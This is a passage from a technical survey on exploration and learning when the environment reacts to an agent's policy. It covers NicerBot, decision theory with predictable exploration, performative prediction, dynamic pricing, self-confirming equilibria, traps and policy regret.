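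The post therefore recommends exploring over policies that can respond to the other player. One such policy is NicerBot, which estimates the probability that the other player will cooperate, and cooperates with a slightly higher probability. If the other player cooperates with probability c and the agent with probability c′, the other player's expected payoff is

1 + 2c′ − c.

NicerBot raises c′ along with c, so the other player's payoff is roughly 1 + c, and full cooperation is best. If c′ were fixed, the other player would do best with c = 0. The small extra probability ensures that two NicerBots cooperate instead of both defecting. An agent that occasionally and visibly adopts NicerBot would therefore see the other player cooperate, and would learn to use the policy more often.

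This works only if the other player takes the agent's policy into account. According to the post, some simple decision-making agents would defect against NicerBot regardless. A shrewder player might defect to teach the agent that only a more generous policy brings cooperation. One commenter replies that NicerBot is hard to exploit in any strong sense, since it won't cooperate with a defector. But the shrewd player responds to what the agent will learn as well as to its current policy, so the agent's trials no longer measure a fixed response.

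### Deciding from an earlier state of belief

An agent that reasons about its own behaviour faces another difficulty when it can predict what it will do. It may evaluate an action by calculating the expected reward given that it takes that action. If it already knows that it will do something else, the action has probability zero, and the calculation involves dividing zero by zero.

Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own action doesn't necessarily help. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is nearly certain to take the left path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would have many other bad effects. It therefore expects going right to turn out badly, and always goes left. Random trials would correct this belief, but only if the agent can't tell when one is coming. If it could, it might treat trials as a special case and learn nothing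 from them about its ordinary decisions.

So the agent must be unable to foresee its trials, while the environment must be able to foresee them. (An agent that simply averages the recorded scores of its past deployments avoids this conflict, because it doesn't calculate anything from beliefs about itself.)

*Predictable Exploration* suggests resolving the conflict by using an earlier state of the agent's beliefs. It assumes that the agent is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will do, and improves them the longer it runs. The decision proceeds in two stages:

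1. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses it to choose a policy, sometimes at random. At this stage it can't yet predict the random choice.
2. It runs the inductor for longer, and the chosen policy determines how to act on the improved beliefs.

Other players who also think for longer can predict the choice from the first stage and respond to it.

Committing to a policy early helps in a variant of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. If the agent thinks until it knows the prediction, taking both boxes looks better whatever the prediction is, and a predictor that expects this leaves the opaque box empty. Ordinary random trials don't help, because the predictor can't tell when they happen. But the predictor can follow a brief early calculation, so if the agent commits to one-boxing at that stage, the predictor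 fills the box.

It is unclear how early the agent should decide. Very early beliefs are chaotic, while later ones may already include knowledge that the agent would be better off ignoring. A follow-up post, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017), leaves open whether there is a principled way to avoid both problems. It applies the two-stage method to several such puzzles, but abramdemski doesn't expect the method to provide the insight that a real solution would. The agent also can't consider every possible rule for using its later beliefs, because there are far too many. It would have to base its policy on a few important beliefs, and nobody has specified how to choose them.

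The original difficulty also returns at the second stage, because by then the agent knows which action it will take, and its estimates for the others may again be undefined. If it keeps using its early estimates, it ignores what it has learned since, but if it updates them, it may lose the ability to compare actions.

Some critics regard this use of exploration as a hack. An agent that is still deliberating doesn't yet know what it will do, and a better theory might use this uncertainty instead of random errors. That objection applies to exploration that serves only to make the estimates well defined in a one-off decision. An agent that faces the same problem many times has another reason to explore, because early trials provide information for later rounds.

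### Agents that predict themselves

An agent might instead infer how others will respond from what it knows about itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent's own behaviour. Such an agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as its observations. If another player may be running the same program, the agent's choice is evidence about what that player will do.

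In one of their examples, two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each agent starts with a probability α that the other is an exact copy. Otherwise, it assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from some large class. Let m_k be the probability that a policy from this class defects in each of the first k rounds if the other player does too. After k rounds of mutual defection, the agent's probability that it faces a copy is

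w = α / (α + (1 − α)m_k).

Cooperating gains 1 if the other player is a copy, because both then get 2 instead of 1. It loses 1 if the other player is independent, whatever that player does. The agent therefore cooperates once w exceeds 1/2, which happens when α is greater than m_k/(1 + m_k).

Suppose α = 0.15 and m_k halves every round. After three rounds, m_k is 0.125 and the threshold is 0.11, so both agents start cooperating and never stop. If m_k never falls below 0.2, the threshold stays above 0.16 and they defect forever. The agents in the first case didn't need to try cooperation to find out that it would work, while those in the second never find out. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because a universe with two copies of one program is simpler to describe than a universe with two different programs.

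They also prove a general convergence result for repeated games in which agents know their own payoffs and observe each other's actions. It assumes that each agent's hypotheses include the true universe and that its beliefs give every possible sequence of actions a positive probability. The agents then approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. The beliefs may still be wrong about actions that no one takes.

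These untested beliefs can support almost any behaviour if the agent must also learn its rewards. Meulemans and colleagues proved that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. The overcautious agent that never fights in the Surprise Game is one example. So agents that predict their own actions still need to experiment. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting active methods such as Thompson sampling to these agents, but leave this to future work.

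### Discovering a predictor that reads probabilities

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts the action itself, a few trials of each action are enough to show what a policy of taking it would bring. A predictor that reads only the probability p of one-boxing is harder to detect, because as long as p stays the same, the data look like those from an ordinary game in which two-boxing always pays 5 more than one-boxing.

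The agent can still discover this predictor by changing p. It uses one probability for many rounds, then another, and compares how often the box is full. With 0.45 and 0.55, it needs about 200 rounds at each for the expected difference to be twice the typical sampling error. With 0.1 and 0.9, ten rounds at each are usually enough.

This comparison fails if the predictor fills the box only when p is exactly 1, because an agent that always explores with some small probability would never see a full box. Bell and colleagues' continuity assumption excludes such a predictor. A predictor that estimates p by running the agent's program many times satisfies the assumption.

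Even a continuous response can be steep. Suppose the predictor runs the program 100 times and fills the box only if it one-boxes every time. The box is then full with probability p^100, and the policy value is

V(p) = 10p^100 + 5(1 − p).

Always one-boxing is worth 10 and always two-boxing is worth 5. But an agent that one-boxes 99% of the time finds the box full only 37% of the time, and earns 3.7. If it judged one-boxing by this result, it would choose to two-box. One-boxing looks better only when the agent's exploration rate is below about 0.7%. Here the predictor responds to the agent's whole policy, including its experimenting, so the agent has to stop experimenting within a deployment to learn what a pure policy is worth.

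### Responding to the draw or to the mixture

Whether randomising over whole policies avoids these errors depends on what the environment responds to. Suppose the agent uses the earlier coin toss between p = 0 and p = 1/2 in the Surprise Game to compare the two policies. If the monster responds to the policy drawn, the agent correctly finds that both are worth 0.5.

If the monster responds only to the overall fighting rate, it is ready a quarter of the time, whichever policy the agent is testing. The agent then records an average reward of 0.5 for p = 0 and 0.625 for p = 1/2. It adopts p = 1/2, the monster is ready more often, and the average reward drops to 0.5. The agent has made the same mistake as when it tried a single fight, because the monster was not responding to the policy being tested.

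Research on strategic classification, where people change their features to get a better decision from a classifier, treats the two cases separately. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) calls them the fractional model and the randomized algorithms model. In the fractional model, people respond knowing only the probability that the learner will pick each classifier. In the randomized algorithms model, they respond after the learner announces which classifier it has drawn.

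Announcing the draw can help the learner as well as the people trying to manipulate the classifier. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) gives three algorithms that use such announcements to make the average regret per round shrink to zero. This is not possible in general in the fractional model, where the learner's mistakes can exceed those of the best classifier by a factor that grows with the number of ways people can change their features.

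Keeping the draw secret has a different advantage, because a mixture can do better than any single policy, as the coin toss does against a monster that responds to the overall rate. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), the learner draws a new classifier for every prediction, so people can respond only to the mixture. The best mixture is never worse than the best single classifier, because always using one classifier is itself a possible mixture. But the agent learns only the mixture's value, not what each policy would earn alone.

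Randomising over policies therefore tests each policy separately only if the environment responds to the policy drawn. The first view's stable mixtures depend on the same assumption. An agent can sometimes make this assumption true by announcing each policy it draws and keeping it in place until others have adjusted. If it can't, it should treat the whole randomising procedure as the policy it has deployed.

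The agent can test which case it faces by changing the coin's bias. If the monster responds to the draw, its readiness on rounds with p = 1/2 stays at 50% whatever the bias. If it responds to the mixture, its readiness on those rounds rises as the coin selects p = 1/2 more often. With a fixed coin, the agent couldn't distinguish a monster that responds to the mixture from one that is ready a quarter of the time regardless of the policy.

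## Can the agent's own data reveal how the environment responds?

An agent that deploys a policy for long enough learns what happens under that policy. To choose a better one, it also has to know what would happen under other policies, which its data may not determine. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value under all the distribution maps that fit the data equally well. More data from the same policy reduce sampling error but cannot make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable.

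In the Surprise Game, suppose the monster's readiness is either q = p, as before, or q = 1 − p, so that the monster relaxes when the agent fights often. At p = 1/2 the monster is ready half the time in both cases, so an agent could play a million rounds there without finding out which monster it faces. We call a policy like this uninformative, because the rival hypotheses predict the same data under it. The best policy, however, differs between the two cases. If q = p, it is p = 1/4, worth 0.5625. If q = 1 − p, it is always to fight, which is worth 1 because the monster is then never ready.

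Now suppose the agent considers both hypotheses equally likely. The policy value is 0.5 + 0.5p − p² under the first and 0.5 − 0.5p + p² under the second, so the average is 0.5 for every p, and moving away from p = 1/2 doesn't improve the next round's expected reward. But a single round at p = 1 would reveal which hypothesis is true, because the agent would get 0 under the first and 1 under the second. The expected reward for that round is still 0.5, and afterwards the agent could get 0.5625 or 1 per round, depending on which hypothesis is true. An agent that considers only the next round's expected reward may never try p = 1.

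An agent can easily escape this trap by accident, because even a slight shift in its beliefs leads it to an informative policy. A shift towards q = p moves it to p = 1/4, and a shift the other way moves it to p = 1. Other traps persist across a much wider range of beliefs.

### Why a fixed prediction rule hides its own effect

A predictive model gives different predictions to different people, so even one deployment contains some variation. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) asked in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* when this variation is enough to reveal the effect of the predictions. In this setting, a person's outcome depends on their features x and the prediction ŷ they receive. For example, a bank's prediction of default affects the interest rate, which affects whether the borrower defaults. Let M(x, ŷ) be the expected outcome for someone with features x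 who receives prediction ŷ. An agent that knows M can calculate the expected outcomes under any new model by plugging in that model's predictions.

Most models are deterministic, so applicants with the same features always get the same prediction, and the bank never sees how they would have fared with another one. Suppose the expected outcome is 0.5x + 0.3ŷ and the bank's model predicts ŷ = x. The bank then observes an average outcome of 0.8x, which it would also observe if the expected outcome were 0.8x and predictions had no effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, data from a deterministic model never identify M if predictions affect outcomes.

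They found three conditions that restore identification. The most direct is random noise in the predictions, which gives similar applicants different predictions and lets the bank compare their outcomes. This identifies M for every prediction the noise can produce, so a narrow range of noise supports conclusions only about models similar to the current one. Some systems already add noise to protect privacy, but a lender can't easily assign interest rates at random.

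Discrete predictions also help. If a bank approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600, applicants at 599 and 601 are almost identical but receive different decisions. A jump in outcomes at the cutoff therefore measures the effect of the decision, an approach economists call a regression discontinuity design. The estimate applies only near the cutoff, unless features and predictions have additive effects on the outcome.

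Lastly, the model may be overparameterised, which here means more complex than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the outcome is αx + βŷ and the model predicts ŷ = x². The observed outcomes then follow αx + βx², so the bank can estimate α from the linear term and β from the quadratic term. This works only if the direct effect is linear, which the bank has to assume.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on census data with simulated responses to predictions. They trained a second model on 200,000 observations to predict outcomes from both the features and the first model's predictions, then evaluated it after replacing the first model with a very different one. When the first model was linear and deterministic, the second attributed the whole outcome to the prediction and did worse than a model that ignored predictions. When they added noise, rounded the predictions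 or gave the first model quadratic features, the second model did as well as one trained on data from the new deployment.

Even a little noise was enough to estimate the effect in this experiment, but the sample was large. The error in the estimate is inversely proportional to the spread of the noise, so halving the spread requires four times as many observations to keep the error the same. With 5,000 observations, errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old ones. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing a model gradually.

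All of this requires that a person's outcome depend on the model only through that person's own prediction, and that the features stay the same. If borrowers affect one another, changing one borrower's prediction has a different effect from changing the model for everyone. The security guard example had the same difference between trying an action and adopting a policy.

### Testing for policy-dependence

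Before estimating how the environment responds, an agent may want to know whether it responds at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that an organisation can run before it deploys any model. The organisation assigns each person a yes-or-no prediction by coin toss, treats each person according to their prediction, and compares the outcomes of the two groups. Groups chosen by an expert or a model would not work, because the people in them would differ from the start.

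Let a₀ and a₁ be the probabilities of a positive outcome in the two groups. With a standard chi-squared test at the 5% level, the number of people required in each group is about

N = 3.84 · [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²].

N is 46 if the probabilities are 30% and 50%, 766 if they are 45% and 50%, and about 19,200 if they are 49% and 50%. At these sizes the expected difference only just reaches significance, so about half of all tests would miss it. Detecting the effect four times out of five requires roughly twice as many people. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to detect with the available number of trials.

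They found no dataset made for studying such effects, so they adapted one from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, which had randomised the position of recommended items on its pages. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The full dataset showed a significant effect for men's items (p = 0.014) but not for women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men's items was so small that samples of 100,000 revealed it only 52% of the time.

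A positive result is easier to interpret than a negative one, because the test can miss a real effect. If a prediction of failure motivates half of all students and discourages the other half equally, the averages are the same and the test finds nothing. The test can also miss an effect if the agent varies only its actions when the environment responds to its policy. In the Surprise Game, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between fighting and playing safe finds the monster equally ready in both cases. To detect the monster's response, the agent has to vary its policy, as with the predictor that reads probabilities.

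In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) use small variations in the policy to calculate confidence regions for a repeatedly retrained model. An error in one round changes the data in the next, so the agent needs to know how strongly the data respond to the policy to calculate the uncertainty in its latest policy. In their experiments, confidence regions calculated without accounting for these inherited errors often did not contain the stable policy.

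### Prices that teach the seller nothing

Economists have studied uninformative policies mostly through pricing. Suppose average demand at price θ is 5 − z(θ − 5), where the seller doesn't know z. At a price of 5, average demand is 5 whatever z is, because all the possible demand curves cross there. So a seller who charges 5 learns nothing about z.

The seller may still want to charge 5. Suppose z is either 0.5 or 2, and the seller thinks 0.5 is twice as likely. The average z is then 1, and the price with the highest expected revenue is 5, which brings in 25. Sales at that price fit both values of z equally well, so the seller's beliefs never change. If z is really 0.5, the best price is 7.5, and if z is 2, it is 3.75. In either case, the best price would bring in 28.1, so the seller loses 11% of the possible revenue every period.

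A seller can reach these beliefs without starting with them. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, report an earlier result by Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi on sellers that always charge the price that currently looks best. With two possible demand curves and one uninformative price, where the curves cross, such a seller's price converges to either the best price or the uninformative one, each with positive probability. As the price approaches the uninformative one, the seller learns less and less from sales, and its beliefs stop changing.

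The seller can avoid this by varying its prices on purpose, but that costs revenue. Suppose z is 1, so that 5 is the best price, and the seller wants to rule out z = 1 + δ. Charging h more or less than 5 costs h² in revenue, and the expected demand at that price differs by δh between the two values of z. If random fluctuations in demand have a variance of 1, the seller can tell the two values apart only when the squares of these differences add up to about 1. The sum of h² over all rounds, which is the seller's regret, must therefore reach about 1/δ².

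If the seller experiments less than this and z is really 1 + δ, it keeps charging about 5 and loses roughly 6δ² per round. Over T rounds with δ = T^(−1/4), the seller loses about √T by learning z or about 6√T by failing to learn it. No pricing method can avoid both losses. *Dynamic Pricing in High-dimensions* gives this argument, following Broder and Rusmevichientong, who proved in *Dynamic Pricing Under a General Parametric Choice Model* that √T is the best achievable rate. A seller can match that rate by setting its price in round t about t^(−1/4) away from the price that currently looks best, since the squared deviations then add up to about 2√T.

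The lower bound describes how regret grows, not how large it is. For a related problem with fairness constraints, *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025) proves that regret after T rounds is at least √T/15,360, which is less than 0.1 when T is one million.

Regret is also much lower if every price that could be optimal is informative. Keskin and Zeevi consider a seller that already knows the average demand at the price it has charged for years. It only has to learn the slope of the demand curve, and charging any other price provides information about it. As long as the best price is some distance from the old one, the seller learns the slope just by charging the price that looks best. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the lowest achievable regret in their version of this problem is of order log T.

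Doing nothing is often uninformative too. Mohammadi (2026), in *Learning to bid and bundle*, simulates an online florist that can pay for search advertising but doesn't know how many clicks a bid would bring, and can't find out by bidding zero. If the florist assigns only a 2% probability to customers responding, and plans by its best estimate, it never bids and loses more than half of the possible revenue every season. With Thompson sampling, it first bids after 50 seasons on average if it draws a hypothesis once per season, and after about three seasons if it draws one every period.

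### Patient agents that still never learn

Greedy sellers fail to learn because they give no weight to information. But as Mohammadi notes, Rothschild showed in 1974 that even a seller that values information and experiments optimally can stop learning before it finds the truth. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) names Easley and Kiefer among the economists who then studied when complete learning is possible.

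Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, proved a much stronger result in December 2026. Their agent chooses an action x from an interval in every round and observes

y = α + βx + noise.

The agent starts with a normally distributed prior over α and β, updates it by Bayes' rule, and maximises its expected discounted reward. Kaji and colleagues showed that for almost all true values of α and β, apart from certain irregular cases, the agent's estimate of the slope β converges to a wrong value with probability one. This holds for every discount factor δ below 1. The agent can work out beforehand that it will never learn the slope.

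In one of their examples, a firm chooses how much advertising effort to shift between campaigns. Its payoff is y − x²/2, so the best action x equals the slope β. Let V be the precision of the firm's estimate of the slope, the inverse of its variance. The firm expects to lose about 1/(2V) per round because it is uncertain about the slope. Moving a distance D from its usual action lowers its payoff by D²/2 now and raises V by about D², which reduces the expected loss in each later round by about D²/(2V²).

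All later rounds together count δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the current one. An experiment's loss and benefit are both proportional to D², so making it smaller doesn't improve the trade-off. By this rough calculation, deliberate experiments stop being worthwhile once V exceeds √(δ/(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.99, this threshold is about 10, and the typical error in the slope is still 0.32 when V reaches it. With δ = 0.9999, the typical error at the threshold is 0.1.

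The firm's action still varies somewhat after that, because random fluctuations in sales keep changing its estimates. Kaji and colleagues proved that this variation dies out too quickly to reveal the slope. As the action gets closer to its past average, new sales figures provide less information about the slope, so they change the slope estimate less, and the action moves less in response. The total information about the slope therefore stays finite.

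In their simulations, δ was 0.6 and the true slope was 1. Firms that began with a fairly precise slope estimate of 0.5 had a median estimate of 0.53 after 1,000 periods, and those that began at 1.5 had a median of 1.36. The firms started with a V of 4, and by the calculation above, deliberate experiments stop being worthwhile once V reaches 1.2.

The theorem assumes that the response is linear, does not change over time, and is among the agent's hypotheses. It also assumes that the noise is normal with a known variance, that payoffs vary smoothly with the action, and that the agent gets information only from its own actions. Kaji and colleagues point out that outside data, compulsory experiments, competitors' actions or natural variation could change the conclusion. The irregular cases, which include those where two actions are tied for best, have probability zero in all three of the paper's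 examples.

The conclusion also changes if the agent is infinitely patient, meaning that it cares only about its long-run average reward. Such an agent can experiment forever without lowering that average, as long as its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, as it does with the √T methods. But for any fixed δ below 1, a method with a positive probability of learning the slope in the regular cases is not optimal, because the reward it gives up by experimenting exceeds the discounted value of what it learns.

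### A policymaker's untested belief

Beliefs can survive in this way whenever an agent's behaviour never tests them. In game theory, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defined an equilibrium of this kind. As in the subjective embedded equilibrium described earlier, each player responds optimally to beliefs that are correct about what happens but may be wrong about untried actions.

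*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) applies this to a government that chooses between high and low redistribution. The government values citizens' income and adds a bonus of 0.5 for the fairness of high redistribution. Under high redistribution, people have no reason to invest, and the government's payoff is 1.5. Under low redistribution, they would invest, and its payoff would be 2. But the government believes that nobody would invest under low redistribution either, so it expects a payoff of only 1 from that policy. It therefore keeps redistribution high, sees that nobody invests, and never learns that its belief about low redistribution is wrong.

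The Lucas critique concerns the opposite mistake, in which a false belief makes a bad policy look good. Fudenberg and Levine give the example of a ruler who taxes harvests heavily only in wartime. Revenue is higher when taxes are high, so the ruler makes the high taxes permanent. Farmers then stop planting and revenue falls to zero. The ruler discovers the error from this loss, but a false belief that makes a good policy look bad produces no such evidence.

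Small experiments can even strengthen the belief. In another of their examples, an international agency recommends that two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, and all the investment goes to the other. In the agency's data, a country's welfare is 0 without a monopoly and at least 3 with one. If neither country granted monopolies, investors would have nowhere better to go, and welfare would be 4 in each.

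Fudenberg and Levine describe two ways a government can learn how investors would respond to a policy it has never tried. If it knows what investors want, it can work out their response. A patient government can also experiment, although the effects of redistribution may take years to appear and are hard to separate from other changes. Fudenberg and Levine also argue that untested beliefs are costly in laboratory games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. Proposers lost three to five times as much by not knowing which offers responders would accept as responders lost by knowingly rejecting money.

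The Surprise Game has a range of self-confirming beliefs. Suppose the true response is q = p, but the agent believes that q = 0.3 + 0.25p. It therefore chooses p = 0.4 and finds the monster ready 40% of the time, as it expected. It earns 0.54, while the best policy would earn 0.5625. The errors in the slope and the constant cancel at the policy the agent uses. If the agent believes that readiness is always 0.5, the stable policy, p = 1/2, is self-confirming.

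### When an incomplete map is good enough

An agent needs to find a good policy, which doesn't always require knowing how the environment responds. On the second view, for instance, if a bank can't isolate its model's effect because the model is deterministic, it can deploy another model and see which loses less money.

An agent can also do well with an inaccurate estimate of the response where the payoff changes little with the policy. In the pricing example of Kaji and colleagues, true demand is 1 minus the price and there are no costs, so the best price is 0.5 and the profit is 0.25. In one group of simulations, the median slope estimate was −1.57 instead of −1. A seller that believes this slope, and whose beliefs match true demand at the price it sets, sets a price of 0.39 and earns 0.238, so a 57% error in the slope reduces its profit by only 5%.

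Sometimes the error does no harm. If the advertising firm can shift its effort by at most 2 and the true slope is 3, it should shift the full amount. It would make the same choice if it believed the slope was 2.5 or 5, so more precise information would not improve its decision.

An agent is at risk when the maps that fit its data disagree about which policy is best and a wrong choice would lose a lot. To check for this, it can calculate how much its current policy would lose compared with the best one under each map it hasn't ruled out. At p = 1/2 in the Surprise Game, the loss is 0.0625 per round if q = p and 0.5 per round if q = 1 − p, and the agent could find out which is true by fighting for one round. The florist has less reason to expect a gain, since it thinks there is only a 2% chance that bidding is profitable. Whether it should test that belief depends on the cost of a few bids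 and how many seasons it expects to stay in business.

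## What if the environment remembers the experiments?

So far, the environment's response has depended only on the policy currently deployed. A bad policy lowered the agent's reward while it was in use, but it didn't change the reward other policies would get later. In real environments, past policies often have lasting effects. For example, customers who leave after a price rise may not come back when the price falls.

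Suppose we change the Surprise Game slightly. The monster's readiness is still q = p until the agent deploys a policy above p = 1/4, but from the next round on, the monster is always ready. Fighting then earns nothing, so the agent's best policy is never to fight, which earns 0.5 per round. The optimal policy, p = 1/4, would have earned 0.5625 in every round. After a single test of a policy above 1/4, the agent therefore loses at least 0.0625 in every later round, or 62,500 over a million rounds. Regret grows linearly however well the agent plays afterwards. A state like this, from which the agent can never regain the value it could have had, is called a trap.

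Most of the search methods described so far would fall into this trap. An agent that retrains from p = 0.2 switches straight to the best reply, p = 1. An agent that tries a grid of policies, or fits a line through p = 0 and p = 1, also deploys p = 1. Even an agent that climbs in small steps falls in, because it measures the slope at p = 1/4 by deploying one policy slightly below and one slightly above. The agent gets no warning from the test, because p = 0.3 earns 0.56 in the round when the agent tries it.

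An agent that suspects a trap but doesn't know where it is should stop early. At p = 0.2 it earns 0.56 per round. Moving to p = 1/4 gains 0.0025 per round if the move is safe and loses 0.06 per round if it triggers the trap. A patient agent should therefore move only if it thinks the risk is below 4%.

Caution can also lose reward. Suppose the agent can't rule out a second monster, which runs away for good when it meets a policy above 1/4, so that every later fight earns 1. Both monsters produce the same data at p = 1/4 and below. An agent that goes above 1/4 loses 0.0625 per round against the first monster, and one that never does loses 0.4375 per round against the second. Randomising doesn't solve this, since an agent that goes above 1/4 with probability 7/8 still expects to lose about 0.055 per round against either monster. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*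 (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the general form of this dilemma the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Without further assumptions, no agent can guarantee a high reward.

### Policy regret

Poland and Hutter (2005) described an early version of the problem in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* and called it an "unfair" environment. The agent repeatedly chooses 0 or 1. It loses nothing as long as it sticks to its first choice, whichever that was. Once it switches, it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does. Any sensible learner soon tries both actions and incurs this permanent loss, which an agent that never experiments avoids.

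Poland and Hutter responded by changing the benchmark to what another strategy could achieve from the agent's present situation. After the switch, every strategy does equally badly, so the agent has no regret. This makes a guarantee possible, but only by ignoring the loss from entering the trap.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, changed the benchmark in the other direction. Let u_t(π₁, …, π_t) be the expected score in round t after the agent has deployed the policies π₁ to π_t. Then

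Policy regret(T) = max over π of Σ u_t(π, …, π) − E[Σ u_t(π₁, …, π_t)], summing over rounds t = 1 to T.

The first sum is what the agent would have earned if it had used π from the start and the environment had reacted to that history. (Arora and colleagues write this for actions and losses, but an action can be a whole policy.) If the environment has no memory and its response doesn't change over time, policy regret equals the regret defined at the beginning.

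Hindsight regret, by contrast, holds fixed the environment's reactions to the agent's actual history. In the game with the trap, an agent that never fights again after its first test plays the best reply to a monster that is always ready. Its hindsight regret stays close to zero while its policy regret grows by 0.0625 per round. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can lower its hindsight regret by provoking the environment into punishing every action equally, since this makes the alternatives look bad too.

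They proved that no algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear in every environment with unlimited memory. If the agent has k ≥ 2 policies, there is some policy y that it chooses first with probability at least 1/k. Suppose the loss is 0 in the first round, and in every later round it is 1 if the first policy was y and 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the agent's expected loss is at least (T − 1)/k, but it would have lost nothing by using any other policy throughout. With ten policies and a million rounds, the expected regret is at least about 100,000.

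This simple environment depends on one fact about the first round and on nothing that happens afterwards, so later learning doesn't help. But the proof constructs a different environment for each algorithm, so an agent that knows something about its environment beforehand may still do well.

EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, can also fail against an environment that keeps adjusting. It assigns a probability to each option and updates it after every round. Suppose the environment copies these calculations and sets each option's loss equal to its current probability. Arora and colleagues report that the probabilities become equal, so with k options the agent loses about 1/k per round. Always choosing the same option would have shrunk its average loss to zero.

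### Limited memory and longer trials

The impossibility disappears if the environment's memory is limited. Suppose the score in each round depends only on the current policy and the m policies before it. Arora and colleagues show how to convert any bandit algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret:

1. Divide the rounds into blocks of length τ.
2. Let the bandit algorithm choose one policy for each block, and use it throughout the block.
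3. At the end of the block, report only the average score to the algorithm.

If the original algorithm has regret R(J) after J rounds, the new one has policy regret of at most

τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ, for τ greater than m.

The first term arises because each of the algorithm's T/τ choices lasts τ rounds. The second allows for the first m rounds of each block, when the environment may still be reacting to the previous policy. The third covers an incomplete block at the end. Longer blocks reduce the second term but raise the first. If R(J) grows as √J, the best block length is of order T^(1/3), and policy regret is of order T^(2/3).

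Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this means blocks of 100 rounds and a regret of 10,000, ten times the 1,000 that the original algorithm achieves when the environment has no memory. The agent doesn't need to know m, but the bound grows in proportion to m + 1. A block serves the same purpose as a long deployment in the second view, which assumed that the environment settles within each deployment.

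Longer trials matter even in a simple game. Tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. With the payoffs given earlier, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating in any single round. But against tit for tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 2 per round, while one that always defects soon earns 1. Poland and Hutter credit earlier researchers with seeing that a trial must therefore last at least two rounds. Their algorithm lengthens its trials over time because it doesn't know how long the environment's memory is. Its average loss approaches that of the best strategy at a rate of only t^(−1/10), so, ignoring constants, the agent needs ten billion rounds to reduce the gap to 0.1.

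Later research extended these results to Markov games, in which the players' actions also change a shared state. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) proves that policy regret is again linear against an opponent who remembers all of the learner's past policies. It falls to order √T if the opponent has a limited memory, follows a rule that doesn't change over time, and responds similarly to similar sequences of policies. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) explains why repeating a policy helps. Once the learner has used it for as many rounds as the opponent remembers, the opponent's response depends only on that policy, so the distribution map applies again.

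### When alternating beats every fixed policy

Policy regret as defined above compares the agent only with policies it could have used throughout, which can be a weak benchmark. Suppose the monster prepares according to the agent's previous policy, so its readiness in round t is p_{t−1}. Any fixed policy p still earns V(p), which is at most 0.5625. But an agent that alternates between p = 0 and p = 1 fights only when the monster is unprepared. It earns 1 when it fights and 0.5 when it plays safe, an average of 0.75.

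*Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) therefore compares the agent with the best possible sequence of choices. Even when the environment's memory is limited, meeting this stronger benchmark can take too many attempts to be practical. In one of the paper's examples, the agent avoids a loss only if its previous m − 1 actions match a secret code. With two actions and a 20-step code, there are about a million codes to try, and failed attempts give no hint of the right one.

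The problem becomes manageable if only the number of repetitions matters. In Malik and colleagues' tallying bandit, the loss from an action depends on how often the agent has taken it in the last m rounds. This model might describe workers who tire, or viewers who get bored with a type of video. Regret against the best sequence is of order mK√T for K actions, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee less than about √(mKT).

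### Populations that adapt gradually

Many environments forget gradually instead of after a fixed number of rounds. Suppose the monster closes half the gap between its readiness and the agent's policy after each round. An agent that switches from p = 1 to p = 1/4 first meets a fully prepared monster, then one that is ready 62.5% of the time, and so on. Over a ten-round trial, p = 1/4 averages about 0.525 after a switch from p = 1 and about 0.575 after a switch from p = 0, while its true value is 0.5625. Because a policy's score depends on the policy tried before it, the order of the trials can change which policy looks best.

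Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, added this kind of memory to the theory of retraining. In place of a distribution map, they use a transition rule, which *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) writes as

D_{t+1} = T(D_t, θ),

where D_t is the current distribution of the data, θ is the deployed model and T is now the rule itself. The rule can describe groups that learn about a new model, or gather the resources to respond to it, at different speeds. Brown and colleagues give conditions under which retraining converges to an equilibrium, and show that this equilibrium is close to an optimal model. A lazier variant of retraining also converges.

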